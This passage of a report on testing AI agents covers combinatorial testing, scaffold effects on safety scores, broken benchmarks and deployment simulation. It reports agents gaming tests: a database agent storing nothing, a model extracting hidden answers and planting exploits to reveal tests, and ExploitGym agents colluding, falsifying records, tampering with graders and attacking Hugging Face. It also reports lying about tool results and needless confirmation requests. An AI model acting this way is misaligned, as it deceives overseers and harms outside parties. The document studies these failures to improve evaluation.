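Software testers have long been able to avoid testing every combination of settings by choosing a small set of tests in which every pair of settings, or every triple, occurs at least once. Such a set is called a covering array, and its strength is the number of settings in each combination it covers. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four factors, two with three values each and two with two values each. These have 36 combinations before any restrictions, but nine tests cover all the allowed pairs.

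The purchasing agent might have three permissions with two settings each. Four tests cover every pair of settings, compared with eight for every combination:

| Test | Email | Files | Payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Colleagues only | Catalogue only | Always need approval |
| 2 | Colleagues only | All files | Small ones need none |
| 3 | Anyone | Catalogue only | Small ones need none |
| 4 | Anyone | All files | Always need approval |

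The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Eight configurations are enough to cover every on-off combination of any two of the 20 tools. In the first configuration, every tool is off. Each tool is then on in exactly four of the other seven, with a different group of four for each tool. There are 35 ways to choose four out of seven, which is more than the 20 needed. Any two tools are both off in the first configuration and both on at least once, because two groups of four out of seven must overlap. Each tool is also on at least once without the other, because their groups differ.

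With 20 on-off switches, 69 configurations are enough to test every combination of settings for any three switches. If a tester set every switch in the 69 configurations by tossing a coin, the expected number of missing three-switch combinations would be 1,140 × 8 × (7/8)^69, or about 0.9. Since this average is below one, at least one set of 69 configurations must include them all.

Pairwise testing can miss the most permissive configuration. In the four-test table, no test combines email to anyone, access to all files and small payments without approval, although each pair of those permissions appears in at least one test. Developers should always add such configurations by hand.

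### Whether agent failures involve few factors

The case for testing only small combinations rests on *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which found that faults in conventional software usually involve only a few interacting factors. If every fault in a program involves at most three factors, a test suite that covers every three-factor combination can expose all of them. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes the premise that faults involve few factors as an assumption of the method. It notes that deep learning researchers have used covering arrays mainly to generate varied inputs, not to predict how interactions affect a model.

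Some evidence suggests that the finding also holds for agents. The leak of supplier prices requires three factors, and Xie and colleagues produced very high failure rates with just two skills. But people devised these examples, and a bad pair is easier to think of than a bad combination of seven things, so the examples don't show how many factors a typical agent failure involves.

A well-known result on planning can be explained without larger interactions, though it might seem to be evidence for them. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, GPT-4 met all the requirements in only 0.6% of multi-day travel plans, although it met single requirements far more often. Later systems that used outside checking programs reached about 65%. An agent that meets each of ten requirements 60% of the time, independently, will meet all ten about 0.6% of the time.

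Even if agent failures involve few factors, covering arrays give weaker assurance for agents than for conventional software. A conventional program with a faulty pair of settings usually fails whenever the pair occurs, so one test is enough, but an agent may fail only sometimes. If a pair of tools causes harm in a third of runs, eight runs will almost certainly reveal it, but detecting a pair that causes harm in one run in 100 takes about 300 runs.

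Each factor in a covering array also needs a short list of values. An agent's email permission can be such a factor, with the values "colleagues only" and "anyone", but the text of an email cannot. Since a model's behaviour can depend heavily on exact wording, a test with one supplier email reveals little about how the agent will handle the next. Testers can sort emails into types, such as routine, urgent and fraudulent, but the array then guarantees coverage only of those types, not of the emails suppliers write.

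The order in which an agent calls its tools also affects risk, and it is hard to test because the tester controls only which tools are available. The agent chooses which to call and when. For example, reading a confidential file and then emailing a supplier is riskier than doing the same things in reverse. A tester could cover every pair of tools in both orders with two runs, one calling all 20 tools in some order and the other calling them in reverse, but dictating the order would remove the agent's choice from the test.

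Covering arrays are a good way to choose configurations if the developer then checks what the agents did in them. The recorded trajectories show which of the 380 ordered pairs of different tools occurred. The developer could count a pair only if the second call used something the first had produced, following Xie and colleagues. If the agent never passes text from the contracts folder to the email tool in any run, the tests provide no evidence about what happens when it does.

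### What a scaffold changes

Replacing the scaffold can change a test result even when the model and tasks stay the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much this affects scores on safety benchmarks. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

The study used six models as they stood in February 2026 and 2,617 benchmark items on four subjects: social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds:

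- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls, here with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, after which the first may revise it once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, gives each to a separate worker call, and has a final call combine the answers.

Even a careful evaluator can test the wrong configuration by mistake. Gringras discarded 2,000 of the original records because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered in place of Gemini 3 Pro. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

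Direct questions produced safe answers, by each benchmark's own definition, 75.9% of the time. Map-reduce lowered this by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as practically equivalent.

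The pooled results conceal a good deal of variation between models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with multi-agent | Change with map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy items) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
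| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Opus 4.6 scored 18 points higher than Llama 4 when both were asked directly, but less than two points higher under map-reduce. A developer who chose between them based on the direct scores would have expected a much larger advantage than Opus 4.6 had under map-reduce.

The near-zero pooled effects also combine larger changes in opposite directions. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on the bias benchmark by about 7.5 points and raised them on truthfulness by about 4. ReAct lowered scores on the refusal benchmark by about 5 points and hardly changed them on the others.

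The most striking contrast was in sycophancy. Under map-reduce, the share of Opus 4.6's answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across the five models with valid data changed by only 0.4 points. Gringras found that Opus 4.6 repeated details such as the user's political views in its sub-questions for half of the items, and Llama 4 did so for a quarter. Such details tended to accompany sycophantic answers, but he found this pattern afterwards and does not claim that the details caused the sycophancy.

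A covering array could also have missed this result, which is specific to one combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. Six models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks make 96 combinations. A covering array needs only 24 of them to include every pair, so it would leave out the other 72. Gringras could see the result because he ran nearly all 96.

#### The missing answer options

Much of the map-reduce effect seems to come from lost information. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the step that split up a question usually dropped the answer options. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras traced, the splitting call received the options 75 times. The first worker never received them, the second did in three cases out of 148, and the third in five out of 125. The final call still received the whole question, but it had to combine answers from workers that had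 rarely received the options.

He then ran a version that gave every worker the options, on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Opus 4.6 answered 189 safely when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 in the new version, which recovered about 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. Because the new version also changed the workers' instructions, these figures only approximate how much the missing options mattered.

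Other comparisons fit this explanation. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning alone did not cause the fall. Two scaffolds with the same name can also behave very differently. In a small trial of DeepSeek on 50 bias questions, Gringras's own map-reduce scaffold lowered the score by 28 points. A version built in LangChain, a software framework for agents, showed each worker the original question and lowered the score by only 4 points.

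Question format affects scores even without a scaffold. On 220 matched items, sycophancy scores were about 20 points higher on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, and bias scores were about 5 points higher. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the gap may come from the graders.

The purchasing agent can lose information in the same way, even though its tasks aren't multiple-choice questions. Suppose a scaffold receives the instruction "buy forty monitors, and ask before spending more than £5,000" and splits it into searching, ordering and paying. If the worker that pays never receives the limit, it may pay £8,000 without disobeying any instruction it received. Gringras recommends checking how many safety-critical instructions reach the final workers. The developer can do this by searching the recorded inputs, which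 uses far fewer resources than thousands of extra runs.

#### How far the results reach

Scaffolds account for only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. However, a share of variation is a poor measure of practical importance here, because most of the variation comes from differences between individual questions. One scaffold that fails an extra 7 answers in 100 adds very little to the total variation, even though a customer would notice the extra failures.

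Gringras also estimated how reliable a single combined safety score would be, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the data are compatible with either a useless score or a very good one. This doesn't prove that such scores are unreliable, but the uncertainty is too large for a developer to reasonably base a release decision on one.

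The study supports testing configurations separately, but it is weaker evidence about the safety of working agents. Its ReAct scaffold had no web, email or payment tools, and only about a quarter of the logged ReAct runs included any tool call. The purchasing agent's developer therefore can't take the small ReAct effect as reassurance. The benchmarks measure fairly mild properties, and Gringras did not test dangerous capabilities or deception. He also built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus 4.6 is excluded from the results, the map-reduce fall shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear.

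### Changes after release

A tested configuration rarely stays the same for long. If the customer wants the purchasing agent to use the company calendar, for example, somebody adds a connector, which gives the agent access to an outside service. This twenty-first tool adds 20 pairs and 190 triples, doubles the number of possible tool sets, and adds about 884,000 five-call sequences. The original tests can't have covered any of these new combinations.

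When an agent is given a new tool, every new combination of tools includes it, which suggests testing it with each of the others. The old combinations need some retesting too, because an extra tool may make an agent worse at using the ones it already had. Albayaydh and colleagues report that failure rates in tool benchmarks generally rise with the size and variety of the tool set.

A new permission can matter more than a new tool. If the purchasing agent could email only colleagues and can now email anyone, it still has 20 tools, but the email tool can now send data outside the company. With five tools that read private data and another four that bring in outside text, this one change creates 20 new combinations of three tools that have everything needed for a leak.

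Updating an agent's model can make harmful actions more or less likely, so a developer can't assume that the newer model is at least as safe. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed the harmful chain of two skills in 4.4% of neutral trials, while its successor, GPT-5.5, did so in 48.1%. After the false security endorsement, Claude Opus 4.5 made the harmful installation every time, while Opus 4.6 did so a quarter of the time.

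Even new wording in the scaffold can change a model's accuracy. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls constant and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. A forceful instruction to look for bias lowered all six models' accuracy on the bias benchmark, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. The models more often answered that they could not tell, even when the passage contained the answer. Similarly, telling the purchasing agent to "be extremely careful about fraud" might cause it to reject legitimate invoices.

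Repeating the full test after every edit would be expensive, and many teams would probably respond by skipping tests altogether. A workable rule ties the size of the retest to what the change can affect:

| Change | Reasonable retest before release |
| --- | --- |
| New model version or new scaffold | The full test suite |
| New tool or connector | The new tool with each existing tool, all new triples that could leak data, and a sample of the old tests |
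| Wider permission, such as a higher spending limit | Every scenario in which the old limit could have prevented harm |
| New instructions or reasoning settings | Known past failures and a broad sample of ordinary tasks |
| Tool or permission removed | A short check that the agent does not find a worse way to finish the task |

These are judgments, not validated thresholds. A short retest can reveal a jump from 4% to 48%, but not a rise from one unauthorised payment in 100,000 tasks to one in 10,000. If a change could plausibly affect such a rare and costly failure, the developer can't rely on the old clean record without justifying why it still applies.

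Mirto and colleagues point to final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI, in which the manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will check them. The purchasing agent's developer could likewise list the connectors that customers may add, test those before release, and have the software block any others until someone has tested them.

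To determine when an agent needs a full retest, the software has to record the running configuration, including the exact model version, and compare it with the last fully tested one. Comparing it only with the previous release is not enough, because ten small changes, each too minor to trigger a full retest, can add up to an agent that nobody has tested as a whole.

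## When a score does not measure what it names

A developer can test the exact configuration it will release, over many runs, and still learn little if the score does not reflect the property it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that property. In psychology, a construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, so it has to be measured indirectly through a test. Safe purchasing is also a construct. The purchasing agent's score is the share of runs in which every payment matched an approval, so it is much better evidence about unauthorised payments than about safe purchasing in general.

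Several faults can separate a score from its name, and each needs a different repair:

- Nobody wrote down a requirement. If the developer never specified that the agent must keep suppliers' prices confidential, no grader will check for it.
- The task or the grader is broken. If the approval list misspells a supplier's name, the program will fail every correct payment to that supplier.
- The agent satisfies the grader without doing the task. If it can edit the approval list, it can pay first and add the approval afterwards.

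### A fast database that stored nothing

In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells an example from a conference talk by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, in which an agent exploited a missing requirement. The coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. It made the store about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests but no longer stored any data.

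The benchmark saved made-up values and then read them back. It generated those values from a seed, a starting number from which a program can calculate a whole series. The agent's version kept only the seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark tried to read it. Every value it returned was correct, but a customer who saved a real address could not have got it back.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, attributes the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what the people responsible for a system want and what they wrote down. Nobody had written that a store must keep whatever values its users supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to say so either. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world. ("Model" here means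 a picture of the environment, not a language model.) The benchmark's values were predictable, unlike the values customers supply.

Fixing one problem can leave the other in place. Unpredictable test values would have defeated the agent's shortcut, but a store that lost everything in a crash might still have passed, because nobody had required it to survive one. Writing down the storage requirement would not have helped much if the test values had stayed predictable, because the benchmark couldn't distinguish a stored value from a recalculated one.

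A requirement gap can also cause a failure by itself. Krentsel and colleagues describe another case, in which an optimiser had to balance the load across a language model's "experts", sub-networks that each handle part of the work. It improved its score by sending some experts no work. The test conditions were realistic enough, but the objective didn't require every expert to take part.

Krentsel and colleagues use "evaluation gap" more narrowly than the *International AI Safety Report* does, to mean that the evaluator accepts a program that breaks a written requirement under conditions the test was supposed to cover. A formal proof can close that gap, but it can't show that the requirements or the assumed conditions are right. Very small, closed problems are exceptions. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255 has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and one rule for the correct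 answer, so a tester can check its arithmetic completely, though not its power consumption.

A purchasing agent has no complete rule that separates good behaviour from bad. People often find it easier to recognise bad behaviour than to describe it in advance. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid one.

Software engineers knew about both gaps long before AI agents. Agents make these gaps more dangerous because they can quickly try many solutions against the same tests, and they may lack the common sense that would stop an experienced engineer from delivering a database that stores nothing. Reward hacking is the usual name for getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

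### Benchmarks with broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. In each task, a model receives a bug report from a public software project and must write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the project's own repair. To select the tasks, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

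- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. One set of tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so many correct fixes failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't requested. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

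The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, which would leave little room for real improvement.

Some models passed the faulty tests by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one task's description and official fix from the task's identification number alone. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, raises scores, while overly strict tests lower them.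 The two errors don't simply cancel out, because memorization helps most on tasks that are hard to solve by skill alone.

Tests can also be too lenient. Krentsel and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct on SWE-bench Verified fail the software developers' own tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the retraction. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

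The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but only 531 remain after removing the 200 that the agents judged broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 of those 200. Some probably had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and in others the model may have guessed what the tests required or found the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

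### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It counts a model as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it planted exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

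The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the six attempts. Counting them as failures assumes the agent could have solved none of the six honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Discarding them assumes the other four tasks are typical, although the agent may have cheated mostly on the hardest ones.

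METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour estimate depends on whether METR detected the cheating correctly and on its decision to count every case as a failure. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result may partly reflect the test set-up.

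METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Some evidence suggests that counting every cheating attempt as a failure can greatly understate what a model can do. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro by Cursor, a maker of coding tools. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs, the agent had looked up the fix instead of working it out. Counting those runs as failures would have cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when Cursor sealed off the change histories and restricted internet access, the score fell only to 73.0%. If these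 second-hand figures are right, the agent could have solved most of the tasks on which it cheated. The choice of scoring rule also matters when there is no cheating. A different rule reversed some of Gringras's findings on scaffolds.

### Agents that attacked the scoring system

In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, largely to learn how to fool a grader. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified vulnerability. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a flag, a piece of data that the software protects.

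OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Broken tasks were a major cause of this. In some ExploitGym tasks, the specified vulnerability unintentionally can't be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

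Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the software. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many therefore tried to make a false success look genuine by replacing the target software with an easier version, falsifying their own records or tampering with the grader. METR found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it analysed, all on a small scale.

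The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR used AI agents to classify the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR considers the grader the main motive, while OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. Because most agents expressed both interests and METR had no time to check the classifications in detail, the evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

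The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the grader looked only for the correct flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. The attack gained them nothing, but it exposed a simpler flaw in the test. The score was supposed to measure the ability to exploit software, yet an agent could have earned full marks without exploiting any.

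OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library copied the hidden original and received a high reward. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also rarely gave up, and were more likely to join the others the longer they could work. They also influenced one another. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task's intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

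Krentsel and colleagues see a requirement gap here, because the task rewarded finding a solution without stating that the agent had to find it inside the test environment. The missing requirement can't be the whole explanation, because METR found that agents often knew they were doing something unintended and carried on. A written rule might not have stopped them.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence of what these agents could do, but weak evidence of how often a released product would behave this way. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production scaffold and system prompt reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. But the behaviour was not unique to this incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR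 urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Scores that are too low

Under-elicitation happens when a weak test set-up draws out less than the agent can do. The test may use a clumsy scaffold, set too short a time limit or allow too few attempts, or safeguards may make the model refuse. An overly restrictive scaffold may explain part of Claude Opus 4.5's low first score on CORE-Bench.

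When a safety claim depends on what an agent cannot do, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Suppose the purchasing agent can get around the approval step in 2% of attempts when a tester simply tells it to try. In a test of ten attempts, there is an 82% chance that all ten would fail. If better instructions raised the success rate to 20%, there would be an 89% chance of at least one success. Impossible tasks also make an agent look less capable than it is. OpenAI uses measurements of coding ability when deciding whether a model poses severe risks, so a broken programming task can affect a safety decision.

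Outside evaluators often lack the time and access to test a model thoroughly. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to test before a release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

An evaluator can guard against a weak set-up by first reproducing a known result. The Center for AI Safety did this for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4. A match shows that the evaluator's set-up is roughly as good as the developer's, but a determined user might still get better performance from the model than either did.

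Stronger elicitation can make a test more dangerous. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' maximum ability, so it switched off safeguards and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do. Both choices contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

### Checking the measurement

Reading trajectories is the most direct way to find out how an agent earned its score. Reading all 3,000 of the purchasing agent's runs, at ten minutes each, would take a person 500 hours. A random sample of 300 would take 50 hours, and if none of them showed cheating, the developer could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the cheating rate is below about 1%. The developer should also read any run with a suspiciously good result.

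AI reviewers are faster than human ones, but they can be expensive and make mistakes. METR used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which involved some 1,300 very long transcripts and the agents' messages. It describes its AI analysts as often unreliable. Trajectories are also poor evidence if the agent can alter them, so the developer should record tool calls somewhere the agent can't reach.

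A second grader can catch failures that the first one misses. Suppose a program misses 10% of bad runs, a reviewer who reads trajectories misses 20%, and a run fails if either grader rejects it. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 2% of bad runs. But if the program also wrongly fails 2% of good runs and the reviewer wrongly fails 5%, together they reject about 7%, and someone has to sort through roughly 200 false alarms for every 3,000 good runs.

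The errors may not be independent, as with a second model that reviews payments. Krentsel and colleagues warn that reviewers who work from the same requirements and assumptions can share blind spots. The customer's purchasing manager, who works from neither, might notice leaked prices at once.

Validating the tasks means checking, before the test, that a correct solution passes and that several deliberately wrong ones fail. This takes a lot of work. The screening for SWE-bench Verified required about 5,100 expert reviews and still left at least 82 faulty tasks. Private tasks reduce the risk of contamination, but specialists have to write them. The material for cybersecurity tasks is also expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that one undisclosed vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

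Developers can also make cheating harder. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes hiding the final checks from a coding agent so it can't tailor its work to them. But the agent then loses feedback it could have used to fix real mistakes, and missing requirements still need human judgment. Lorica recommends enforcing important limits through permissions instead of instructions. If the purchasing agent can read the approval list but not change it, it can't add an approval after paying.

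A test should also let the agent report that a task cannot be done. The instructions could list this as a valid answer, and the grader could give credit for it when it is true. That would remove one reason to cheat on impossible tasks, although the agent might then give up too early on some hard but possible ones.

If some cheating remains, the tester can report the score under each reasonable scoring rule, as METR did. A developer can still act on the result if every rule leads to the same release decision. If the decision depends on the rule, the developer needs a better test before using the score to justify a release.

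## Test environments that differ from real use

The purchasing agent's developer can test the right configuration over enough runs, with a sound grader, and still get a misleading failure rate because the mock office is tidier than a real one. Environment fidelity is how closely the tools, data, people and consequences in a test match those in real use.

### What a mock office leaves out

Each simplification can bias the result in either direction:

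| Missing from the test | How the agent can look safer than it is | How it can look less safe than it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live external state | Prices and stock never change between the approval and the order | Mock web pages contradict one another and cause mistakes that real ones wouldn't |
| Tool errors and delays | The agent never has to decide whether to repeat a payment | A crude mock tool lacks the status check that would have prevented a mistake |
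| Messy data | Every invoice matches its order | Suppliers have no history that would help the agent spot a fraud |
| Real users | Nobody gives a vague approval, changes their mind or insists on speed | Nobody answers when the agent asks for permission |
| Irreversible consequences | The developer resets the office after each run, so later damage never counts | The agent takes risks with mock money that it would not take with real money |

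Suppose each task involves one payment, and the real payment service fails to confirm one in 200 payments that went through. If the agent then pays again a tenth of the time, the customer will see about 100 duplicate payments a month. Testing against a mock service that always replies will never reveal this fault. With a realistic rate of missing replies, 3,000 runs have a 78% chance of producing at least one duplicate. If the developer deliberately withholds the reply in 300 runs, it should see about 30 duplicates.

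Simplifying a complicated test environment can bias the result upward in some ways and downward in others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which an agent has to gain administrator control of the research department's computers. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

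Several features of Zero Energy made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond. AISI had turned off one Windows defence because it worked badly inside virtual machines. A router error also let the agents reach internal services without first breaking in from outside.

Other features probably made the test harder. The network had no real users to make mistakes and no forgotten old systems. The agents also had no internet access, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI regards the results as the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That is reasonable for this network, but it doesn't establish how the agents would do against a company with an alert security team.

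Changing one of these differences and rerunning the test is more informative than listing them, because a list can't show the net bias. AISI plans to start agents both outside and inside the next version of the network, which should show how much the router error helped.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also take its test inputs from real use, as in deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI. It has five steps:

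1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast for the release.
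5. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The last step lets the developer find out whether its forecasts were any good.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine covered behaviour such as inventing facts, lying about tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The main accuracy figures cover the rate of each category in each of the three later releases, or 60 rates in all.

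Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; the team made the forecasts for earlier releases retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered predictions before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new predictions a day before anyone in the study looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, so it can be compared with deployment simulation on 27 changes between releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

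This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of deployment simulation. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model scored zero and the test therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right on nine of the ten remaining large changes and Challenging Prompts on seven. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, deployment simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. A developer can't restrict its forecasts to large changes, because it learns their size only after the release. Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, deployment simulation was right on about 84% of the large changes.

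The method also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, although the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The forecasts correlated strongly with the outcomes (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some misbehaviours are dozens of times more common than others in every release.

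A harder test is whether deployment simulation beats simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it did so in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The average used a score that measures how improbable the real counts would have been if the forecast were right, so a large error on a common misbehaviour costs a lot. These categories, in cases per 100,000 replies, show some of the best and worst forecasts:

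| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

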